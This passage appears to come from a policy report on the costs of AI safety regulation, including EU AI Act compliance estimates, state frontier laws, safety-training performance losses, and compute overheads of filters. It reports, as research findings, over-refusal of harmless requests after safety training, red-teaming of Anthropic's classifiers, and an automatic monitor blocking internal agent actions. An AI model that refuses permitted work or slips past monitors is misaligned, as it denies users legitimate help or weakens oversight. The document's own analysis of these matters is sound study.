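Companies may exaggerate costs strategically, since regulators get much of their cost data from the companies they are about to regulate. Industry sent most of the comments on EPA's water rules in the 1970s, including almost all the specific ones, and between drafts the rules became looser while the cost estimates rose. Harrington and colleagues add that companies are quick to correct a forecast that is too low, but nobody has the same reason to correct one that is too high. Some high estimates are innocent. An engineer pricing a proposed rule will quote equipment already on the market, because time spent designing something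 cheaper would be wasted if the rule never passed.

AI developers are likely to exaggerate costs because a few of them hold nearly all the data on what training and testing cost. People may also keep quoting a warning about a strict bill after a milder one has replaced it. For example, an estimate for California's vetoed SB 1047 would be much too high for SB 53.

**Some forecasts assume that technology stands still.** Laws often require an agency to show that existing equipment can meet a standard, so the agency prices that equipment and ignores anything still in development. AI forecasts are especially prone to this error because the field changes fast. A cost estimate for safety tests run by human experts could be out of date within a year if AI agents take over most of the work.

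Forecasters can also expect too much of technology. EPA assumed that companies would soon make large amounts of fuel from grasses and farm waste, but they didn't. As Morgenstern recounts, a study of the credits that fuel companies had to buy put the cost in 2013 as much as 1,400% above EPA's forecast, although speculators had probably pushed up the price. Forecasters could underestimate the cost of a rule requiring developers to prove that a very capable model is safe in the same way, because nobody yet has a reliable method for doing that. Invention also can't shorten a fixed waiting period, only give developers more useful things to do during it.

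In some cases, costs came in below forecasts partly because companies had time to prepare. Before the United States restricted CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, companies spent two years working hard on replacements. If the rule had taken effect immediately, its cost would probably have been closer to the early forecasts.

Forecasts overstate the cost of a rule when they count what firms would do anyway. Textile mills were going to modernize because of foreign competition, and their new machines made less dust. Fraas and colleagues report that carmakers were already developing low-emission paints before EPA's 2004 rule on car painting, but EPA expected most plants to install expensive equipment. The IIF made the same mistake about bank capital rules. The error is very likely in AI forecasts too, because the leading developers already test their models and publish safety policies. It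 will be smaller for a developer that does little safety work now, and for a duty that goes beyond what any company does voluntarily.

Firms sometimes spend less than forecast because they don't fully comply. Three steel companies were expected to spend about $91 million to meet OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, which release cancer-causing fumes. A survey found they had spent between $5 million and $7 million, largely because they had not fully complied. Employers relied mainly on hygiene and protective gear to comply with the lead rule in the table, and in 1994 the air in many plants still contained more lead than the rule allowed.

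AI rules written in general terms encourage the same response. SB 53 lets a developer design its own safety framework, so a company could publish a vague one at little expense. A low actual cost would then suggest that the law had achieved little. Anyone who compares AI cost forecasts with actual spending should also check whether companies did the testing and did it well.

**Leaving out indirect costs.** The first four errors tend to make forecasts too high, but this one makes them too low. Official forecasts usually count equipment and running costs but omit managers' attention, discouraged investment and slower innovation. Two 1990 models of the whole American economy put the long-run cost of environmental regulation 30% to 50% above direct spending. Estimates for individual industries vary widely. In one study of steelmakers, each extra dollar of reported spending on pollution control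 was associated with a rise of up to $12 in total costs. A study of 11 industries found a rise of only about 80 cents, which suggests some of the spending saved money elsewhere.

The apps lost to the GDPR fall into this category, as would most of the harm that AI companies warn about. A tally of spending on lawyers and auditors would leave out sales lost during a delay, or a research project that a developer dropped because its best engineers were writing safety reports.

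Whether a forecast is likely to be too high or too low depends on the rule. For reporting and testing duties, most of the cost is direct, and a company's forecast is more likely to be too high than too low. For a waiting period or a power to block models, the indirect cost could be many times the direct cost, so a low official estimate deserves as much suspicion as a high industry one.

### When a company wants the rule to look cheap

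*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a company can gain from a costly rule if its rivals suffer more. The chemical company DuPont may have been an example, because it held patents on several promising substitutes for CFCs and could expect to win customers when CFCs were phased out. A company in that position has reason to understate the rule's cost, but early forecasts for the CFC phase-out were still too high.

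The GDPR also seems to have hurt small companies more than large ones, at least at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called for more countries to adopt rules like the GDPR. He may have been sincere, but Facebook was also better able than most companies to comply with such rules.

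The design of a rule affects whether companies overstate or understate their costs. The economist Evan Kwerel showed in 1977 that companies facing a pollution fee would want to understate their cleanup costs, because a regulator who thinks cleanup is cheap can reach its target with a low fee. Under tradable permits, they would want to overstate those costs, hoping the regulator would issue more permits. A waiting period gives AI developers a reason to overstate, since an agency that believes each week of delay is ruinous will probably choose a shorter wait.

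In AI, large developers that already do what a rule would require have the most to gain from understating its cost. The size thresholds in current laws protect most start-ups, but not second-tier frontier developers, which have less revenue to cover the same fixed costs. A second-tier developer's accounts would be a better guide to how heavy the burden can get, if someone outside the company could check them.

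## The cost of paperwork, staff and audits for AI developers

Compliance is the easiest cost of a safety rule to estimate, because it consists mostly of staff time and auditors' fees. The most quoted figure is 17%, which a study of the EU's AI Act gave as a share of the cost of building certain AI systems. Within three months of the study's release, a think tank had used that figure to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion. People still cite both numbers.

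### Where the 17% came from

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of five duties that the European Commission was considering for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or mark exams. The Commission ordered the study to support its first draft of the AI Act, and Andrea Renda led the work from CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. The team imagined a system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks each duty would involve, and estimated how many minutes each task would take, using a method that Germany's statistical office uses to estimate the cost of red tape.

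| Duty | Yearly cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Checking training data | €2,763 |
| Keeping documents and records | €4,390 |
| Providing information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total cost is about €29,000, or 17.2% of €170,000. About €11,000 of that pays for 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour. The rest covers security testing, some extra data and a fifth of a full-time post.

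Renda and colleagues then subtracted the cost of what companies would do without the law. They had no direct measurements of this, so they assumed that the IT industry could avoid half the cost, ranked other industries by how much they use data, and assumed these would catch up over time. This lowers the average cost to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025.

Several of the study's cost assumptions look too low. Most experts at one of the team's workshops said that AI specialists earn more than the assumed €32 an hour. The study also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants and the cost of a delay in reaching the market. A certificate from an independent inspector would cost another €16,800 to €23,000, which could bring the total for one system to 31% of its development cost, but the final Act lets most stand-alone high-risk systems skip that inspection.

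The 17% figure may be reasonable for a €170,000 system, but it is useless for a frontier model. It would imply $170 million of compliance work a year for a developer that spends $1 billion on a model, though that developer doesn't have thousands of times as many forms to fill in. The 2021 draft also lacked the duties on general-purpose models that now apply to OpenAI or Google, which the EU added later.

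### From 17% to €31 billion

The larger number came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Its analyst Benjamin Mueller calculated that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20% (*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). In September 2021, three of the CEPS authors replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* that he had "probably" multiplied their 17% by all the AI investment they expected in Europe.

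The sum is easy to repeat, because every version of it has the same form:

cost = AI investment × share of systems covered × overhead rate.

Adding up the yearly figures in the study's higher forecast gives a total of €182 billion in European AI investment from 2021 to 2025.

| Systems covered | Existing practice subtracted? | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | No | €31.3 billion |
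| All | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| 10% | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |
| 10%, with outside certification | Yes | €4.4 billion |

The first row matches Mueller's total, although his figure for 2025 alone, €10.9 billion, is slightly below the study's €11.4 billion. The fourth row, based on CEPS's reading, is 13 times smaller than the first. Nearly all of the gap comes from how many systems the law is taken to cover. Subtracting the cost of existing practice lowers the figure by less than a quarter.

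Mueller agreed that the dispute is mostly about one assumption, telling a reporter that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Commission expected between 5% and 15%. Mueller's report classed about 35% of the economy, by value, as high-risk. If AI spending is spread evenly across the economy, even that share would reduce the €31 billion estimate to about €11 billion. CEPS researchers thought 35% was far too high, because the draft covered particular uses rather than whole industries. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

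Mueller also said that his figure allowed for a quality management system, a set of documented internal procedures that costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff had left out this cost because they believed that most companies making AI already had such a system. But the €31 billion total can be reproduced without this cost, so Mueller's point does little to defend it.

Mueller's other headline figure is a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS objected that its own numbers were "actually different", which was not quite fair to him, because its study puts the first-year cost for a company with 100 employees and no existing quality management system at €264,400 to €401,450. Mueller quoted the top of that range, but he left out that a company which already has such a system would pay much less.

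The claim that investment would fall by almost 20% is less well supported. If the law covered every AI system and companies paid a 17% overhead out of fixed AI budgets, they would buy about 15% less AI. The drop would be smaller if the law covered only some systems.

None of the projections in the table came true, because the study assumed that the law would take effect in 2022 and the high-risk duties were still not in force at the end of 2025. Companies may have spent money preparing for these duties, but they did not yet have to comply with them.

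### How the numbers were used

People began quoting the 17% figure without its limits almost at once. An April 2021 DataGuidance headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, described it as a share of total AI investment costs. Four years later, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gave it as an overhead of "as much as 17%" on the AI projects that the Act affects, which is close to what the study found. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gave it as up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, with no mention of high-risk uses. Both papers cite the CEPS reply, which was written to stop people from applying the number too widely.

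An industry article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, later used the €31 billion figure in its headline while calling for the EU to postpone the Act. It also cites an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues give the same figure, but as their upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. Their figure for Europe was €0.7 billion. If DIGITALEUROPE took its number from them, its estimate is more than four times too high.

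Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, also called for a pause to the high-risk rules. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he said that the GDPR had raised European companies' data costs by 20% compared with American ones. The 20% appears to come from Demirer and colleagues' study of cloud-computing records. But data is a small part of most companies' spending, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same research estimated that total production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%.

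In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems, and longer for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU has since adopted a delay. The Commission's main argument was that the technical standards for compliance were late. That is a better reason than the €31 billion figure, because a company can't budget for a test that nobody has defined. The big totals seem to have mattered more in the campaign for a delay than in the official case for it.

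In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by ITIF in September 2026, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act burdens American companies most, because they supply most of Europe's AI, and that this helps China. The evidence is about market share and fines. American chatbots get more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese chatbots get 0.03%. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, although Microsoft, for example, gets less than 5% of its revenue from AI.

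A company that complies with the rules doesn't pay fines. The 7% ceiling applies to banned uses such as social scoring, while the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3%. Nagrath has a stronger point if the rules are so vague that a careful company could break them by accident, because it would then overspend to be safe. But market shares can only show who would bear the cost of complying, not whether that cost is $1 million or $1 billion. Chinese developers avoid it because they have hardly any European customers, and they would bear it if they gained more.

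### What American officials and language models estimated

American officials have published very little on what frontier developers would pay to comply. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimates the state's own costs, such as $2.5 million to plan a public computing project. Such analyses are meant to protect the state budget, not to add up companies' expenses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, doesn't estimate developers' costs either.

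The closest thing to an official figure for frontier developers comes from a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to apply to no more than 15 companies. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calculated that this would be 333 hours per company (Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). If the rule applied to only five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each. Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low.

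California has estimated costs in more detail for its privacy rules, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as AI companies. After talking to people in industry, the state's economists assumed that a business would need 120 hours to write its first privacy risk assessment. They valued that time at $56.40 an hour, the average wage of an office assistant, a compliance officer and a lawyer, for a total of $6,768 per business. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to write one, the first year would cost $354 million. The state narrowed the rules before adopting them in 2025, so these estimates are for a stricter draft.

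Rinehart doubted the official figures for compliance hours, so he asked three AI chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate how long the work would take.

| First-year hours per company | Official | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 380–1,140 | 280 |

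The table only partly supports Rinehart's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. Claude's and Grok's estimates were above the official figures for all three rules, but ChatGPT's range included the official figure for risk assessments and was mostly or wholly below it for the other two. The models' estimates were more consistent for later years, when all three put the time needed to comply with California's rules above the state's estimate. In a later AEI article, Rinehart wrote more cautiously that the models' estimates were often close to the official figures but higher for continuing costs.

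Agreement between chatbots is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text, including years of complaints about red tape, and have no experience of complying with regulations. The exercise is still a useful reason to check the official numbers, which may be no better founded. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which Congress's auditors examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

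Rinehart's ten-year totals need checking too. He puts the cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the state's estimates add up to between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion over ten years, even before discounting. The state expected the assessments to cost $207 million in the first year and between $31 million and $62 million in each year after that. Rinehart's totals for the rules on automated decisions also seem to be about ten times too high.

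For the later article, Rinehart had chatbots read New York's RAISE Act, before the state softened the law in 2026. They estimated that a frontier developer would initially need between 1,070 and 2,810 hours to comply, or roughly one full-time employee. At a generous $200 an hour, the upper estimate comes to about $560,000. This figure is as unreliable as the others, but it comes from a critic of the law and is still tiny for a company that trains frontier models.

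### The same bill for a large company and a small one

If a frontier developer employs 50 people on compliance at a cost of $1 million each per year, including stock compensation and overheads, it spends $50 million a year, or 0.1% of an annual revenue of $50 billion. Fifty people work about 100,000 hours a year, which is about 35 times the chatbots' upper estimate for the RAISE Act, so this is a pessimistic estimate for a reporting law. It could still be too low if the 50 people are researchers whose work is worth more to the company than their pay.

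For smaller companies, the same bills look very different.

| Annual revenue | Bill of $50 million | Bill of $560,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| $50 million | 100% | 1% |

In practice a small company wouldn't need 50 people, because it has fewer models and fewer staff to train. Renda and colleagues tried to allow for this in their estimate of what a quality management system costs. They assumed that about half of the cost of setting one up is fixed and the other half grows with the number of employees:

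total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100).

For a company with 100 employees and one high-risk product, the first year costs between about €2,600 and €4,000 per employee. For a company with ten, the formula gives between €17,700 and €25,200 per employee. The half-and-half split is a guess, but the cost per employee is almost certainly higher for smaller companies.

A compliance bill can take a much larger share of profit than of revenue. For Mueller's small business, with a turnover of €10 million, a €400,000 bill is 4% of revenue, but he estimated that it would take about 40% of profit. He later cited a study of the GDPR by three Oxford economists, which found that profits fell by 12.5% at small IT companies and 4.6% at large ones (Mueller, in *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a more recent estimate of 2.1%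 for technology companies, but treats the heavier burden on small firms as the most reliable finding in this research.

American frontier laws address this problem by exempting small companies. The RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Like SB 53, it applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At that threshold, the smaller bill in the table is about 0.1% of revenue and the larger is 10%. The larger bill would be a serious burden, but no state law comes close to requiring 50 staff.

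Under the revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing now avoids the heaviest duties, although it could easily afford them and its models may be just as dangerous as those of developers with high revenue. New York's original law would have covered such a start-up. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that law defined large developers as those that spent more than $100 million on computing power in total and more than $5 million on a single model.

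Europe's rules for high-risk AI depend on what a system does, so they can apply to a company of any size. Small companies get help rather than an exemption, including priority access to "sandboxes" where they can test products under a regulator's supervision. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), companies with fewer than ten employees and less than €2 million in turnover can also run a simpler quality management system.

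Outside audits would add the most to these costs. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required one every year, but SB 53 dropped that requirement, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. In the CEPS study, an outside inspector spends about 49 hours on a product and charges €18,200, while the company's own staff spend 150 hours and cost €4,800. If ten specialists spent 12 weeks auditing a frontier developer at $500 an hour each, they would charge $2.4 million, or 0.5% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Finding the specialists may be harder than paying them. Renda and colleagues warned that qualified inspectors were "in extremely short supply", and frontier developers want to hire many of the same people.

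### When companies already do the work, or have to do it twice

Most of the hypothetical $50 million would not be an added cost. If the developer already employs 40 of the 50 people to test models and write safety policies, the law adds ten, who cost $10 million, or 0.02% of revenue. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the leading ones were already publishing such documents when it passed. Commission staff made the same argument when they left quality management systems out of their estimate, but it holds only for companies that already have those systems.

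A framework costs a company more when the law requires it than when it is voluntary, even if the document is the same. The state can fine the company for breaking a required framework, so lawyers will read every sentence before the company adopts it.

Overlapping laws could push the cost back up. If complying with one state's law takes *h* hours, and each further law requires a company to redo a share *d* of that work, then *n* laws take

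*h* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *d*] hours.

If complying with one state law takes 2,810 hours, the chatbots' upper estimate, and each additional law means redoing a fifth of the work, complying with ten laws would take about 7,900 hours, or four full-time employees. If the laws have nothing in common, it would take 28,100 hours, or fourteen employees. Even fourteen employees would be a trivial expense for a company earning $50 billion, but a noticeable one for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

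So far *d* looks small. Cooley reports that New York rewrote the RAISE Act to use California's revenue threshold and its general definition of catastrophic risk. New York also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The deadlines for reporting accidents still differ, but a developer can meet both by always following the shorter one. That is usually New York's 72 hours, but California allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also stops Californian cities and counties from adding their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

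The hours spent on paperwork would matter less than a conflict between state laws, for instance if one state made a developer publish a test result that another told it to keep secret. A single federal law pre-empting state laws would prevent that. It would save little paperwork while state laws copy one another, but much more if they diverge. Divergent laws are already something of a problem in Europe. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU's digital laws are each well targeted but create a lot of complexity together.

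### Letting AI do the paperwork

AI may lower the cost of complying with AI rules. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists tasks that AI agents should increasingly be able to do, such as testing models for weaknesses, filing transparency reports, following changes in the law and writing to regulators. The agents can't guard a data center or shorten a waiting period, and some kinds of testing need people.

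Its two authors, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, suggest writing an "automatability trigger" into the law, so that a rule would take effect only once AI tools could do the compliance work for less than a set cost. This would particularly help small companies, which can buy software more easily than they can hire a compliance department. A government could also pass a rule early without making companies comply while it is still expensive to do so.

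The rule might start only after the models it was meant to control had arrived, because AI that can reliably test a frontier model and report on it would itself be very capable. Someone would also have to decide when the trigger had been met, and companies that wanted to delay the rule would have reason to argue that the tools weren't ready. A trigger makes more sense for routine reporting than for a duty meant to prevent a catastrophe.

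Automated compliance checks also have to be accurate. Marino and Lane imagine an "Inspector" program that continuously checks an AI system against the law, and a "Mechanic" program that fixes any violations. They regard a false pass as the worst error, since the system would go on breaking the law unnoticed. An Inspector also depends on information from companies about their data and models, and Marino and Lane describe verifying that information without access to the underlying data as an open problem. A developer whose own AI writes its safety reports would need someone else to check them, which brings back part of the cost of an audit.

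The tools for sale today are much simpler. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines programs that help small companies and individual developers work out what the Act requires of them. These could save a small company some legal fees. A frontier developer would save more by automating the tests themselves, but it would spend part of the saved wages on computing power to run them.

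## The cost in computing power and model performance

Computing power is a frontier developer's largest expense, so a safeguard that uses even a little of it can cost more than a compliance department. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and earned $11.6 billion in revenue, according to the prospectus for its initial public offering, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). One percent of that computing spending is $56 million a quarter, while the hypothetical 50-person compliance team described earlier would cost $50 million a year.

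Safety work can also make a model worse at useful tasks. That loss doesn't appear in a company's accounts, so researchers have to measure it by testing the model with and without a safeguard.

### Where safety work touches a model

A developer can leave material on, say, attacking computer networks out of the training data. After pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, the developer can train it further to answer honestly and refuse dangerous requests. It can run filters that check conversations while customers use the model. Its staff also test the model for dangerous abilities and research better safety methods.

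Training a model to refuse requests and removing material from its training data use little computing power, but they can make the model less capable. Filters leave the model unchanged, but they add computation to every answer and block some harmless requests. Safety tests and research also use computing power.

We can compare safety measures by how much extra computing power a developer would need to perform as well as it would have without them. A filter that adds 10% to the computing power used for each answer requires 10% more chips to serve the same customers. If safety research takes a share *s* of all the chips, the developer needs 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as many to leave its other work unchanged. That is 6.4% more chips for a share of 6%, and 25% more for 20%.

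Lost performance is harder to convert. Models trained with more computing power generally score higher on tests, so a developer could make up a loss by training a bigger model. If a score rises by *g* points each time training computation doubles, and a safeguard lowers it by *x* points, the developer needs

2^(*x* ÷ *g*)

times as much computation to recover. If each doubling adds 5 points, a loss of 1 point takes 15% more computation to repair, and a loss of 10 points takes four times as much. The answer depends heavily on *g*, which varies from test to test and shrinks as scores approach 100%. It is also closer to a ceiling than an estimate, because a developer that finds a cheaper repair will use that instead.

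### Training a model to behave

The best-known early measurement of an "alignment tax" comes from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Long Ouyang and colleagues. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which could only continue a piece of text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

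The adjusted model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding back some of the original text-prediction training greatly reduced these declines.

Users still preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model on human feedback took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Without this training, OpenAI would have needed a far larger model to please users as much, so the tax was negative when measured by user preference. OpenAI later used the same method for ChatGPT.

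This is the best evidence that safety work can pay for itself, but it mostly concerns behavior that customers notice, such as following instructions and making up fewer facts. A law requiring that kind of training would add little cost because developers already want to do it.

Refusal training appeared to reduce performance more once developers began selling reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. In one version, each example contained the same short reasoning passage followed by a refusal. The share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60% to under 1%, but its average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, below its score before it was trained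 to reason.

In the other version, the examples contained long chains of reasoning. The average score fell only to 56.3, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful questions. Some of these numbers are noisy because one of the three tests, a high-school mathematics competition, has only 30 questions.

The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the computation it used was minor compared with the lost performance. If each doubling of training computation adds 5 points, regaining the lost 31 points would take about 70 times as much computation. No developer would pay for that when they could instead replace 1,000 badly chosen examples, as researchers did.

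Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training hurt performance because it used text that people or other models had written in an unfamiliar style. They had a smaller model put the safety examples into its own words before they trained it on them. With the original short refusals, its average score fell from 57.8 to 18.5. With the reworded ones, it fell to 48.7, while its safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%.

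Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further by training models on safety, mathematics and coding at the same time. Each step of training moves a model's parameters in some direction. If the direction *s* that improves safety points partly against the direction *r* that improves reasoning, their method removes the part that conflicts:

*s*′ = *s* − [(*s* · *r*) ÷ |*r*|²] × *r*.

A very small step along *s*′ should not harm reasoning, but real training steps are larger, so the guarantee is only approximate. The correction seems to matter less than the rest of the method. Without it, a mid-sized model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on a coding test.

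| Study and training method | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, reworded refusals | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 73.4 | 73.8 |

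The three studies used different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row. Averages can also hide losses on individual tests. In the fifth row, the model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge rose slightly. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the closest in size to a frontier model, a general-knowledge score fell by 1.3 points. If each doubling of computation adds 5 points, recovering that loss would take about 20% more computation.

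*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that safety training will "inevitably" reduce a model's general performance. That now looks too strong for reasoning scores. The more persistent problem is that models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Sun and colleagues found that their training raised such refusals from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. Researchers write these test questions to be confusing, so the rate for ordinary customers would be far lower.

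### Filters and tests

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for requests and answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because the filters are AI models themselves, they add to the computing power needed to run the model they screen, by 23.7% according to the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They also raised the share of conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

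Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a year later the extra computing power required had fallen to about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The old system ran separate models over every conversation. The new one first uses a "probe", a simple formula applied to signals the main model has already computed while writing its answer. In an example based on two of Google's models, a probe needs about 380,000 operations for each word or piece of a word, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. The probe sends only the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a second, more careful filter.

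The system that used less computing power was also harder to defeat. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight of the dangerous questions they had to ask.

The new system's main gain was that it used less computing power, and the improvement for harmless users is less clear. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the old system in the original paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared successive designs, they put the old system's rate at 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. These rates also include requests that the filter was right to refuse.

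At Anthropic's scale, that gain is worth a lot of money. The company's prospectus implies that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). If a filter covered all of that work, an overhead of 23.7% would cost up to about $360 million a quarter, while 1% would cost up to $15 million. A cost forecast that assumed the 2025 technology would not improve would have been more than 20 times too high within a year. Regulators made the same mistake about pollution equipment.

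The 1% figure excludes the work of the researchers who built the system, and it covers only one category of danger. The probe also needs access to the main model's internal signals, so a company that rents someone else's model usually can't build a probe for it. If a developer releases a model's weights (its full set of parameters), users can run the model without any filter.

Developers also monitor the AI agents that work inside their own companies. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some figures for this monitoring at Anthropic. In August 2026 an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 records a week for a closer look, and people reviewed about 50 of them. The monitoring therefore relies mostly on computing power rather than staff, but the report doesn't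 give the amount of computing power used.

Testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training or serving it. The attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' study sent about 1.7 million queries to four versions of the filters. ChatGPT received about that many prompts every minute in July 2025, when OpenAI put the daily total at about 2.5 billion. Tests in which an agent works on a task for hours use much more computation per attempt. Even so, skilled staff and any delay to the release probably cost more than the computing power.

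### When the lost skill is a dangerous one

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material reduced the improvement by about a sixth. Changing the training data is more useful to Moonshot than adding a filter, because the company released the model's weights and users could switch a filter off.

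A fall in a model's hacking score is partly the intended effect of the safeguard, much as the GDPR was meant to make companies store less personal data. But the same knowledge helps defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If security firms would pay a developer $30 million a year for a model's hacking skill and criminals would pay $10 million, removing the skill would cost the developer $40 million a year in sales. The lost sales to criminals are a private cost and should not count as a cost to society. The lost defensive work is a social cost, which should be weighed against the attacks that removing the skill prevents.

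Removing data may also damage related skills. A model trained on less text about cyberattacks might write worse networking code, and a test of hacking ability wouldn't detect that loss. To measure it, a developer would have to compare models trained with and without the data on ordinary programming tasks.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic has tried to keep legitimate customers. The two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In the example, this would let Anthropic keep most of the $30 million without selling to criminals. But Anthropic has to check who its customers are, and some honest ones, such as independent researchers, may not qualify.

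The difference between weakening a skill and restricting access to it also matters for the race between countries. Moonshot's method weakens the skill in the model itself, for the developer as well as its customers. A developer that only restricts access can still use the skill for its own research or provide it to its government, so it need not lose any of its lead in capability.

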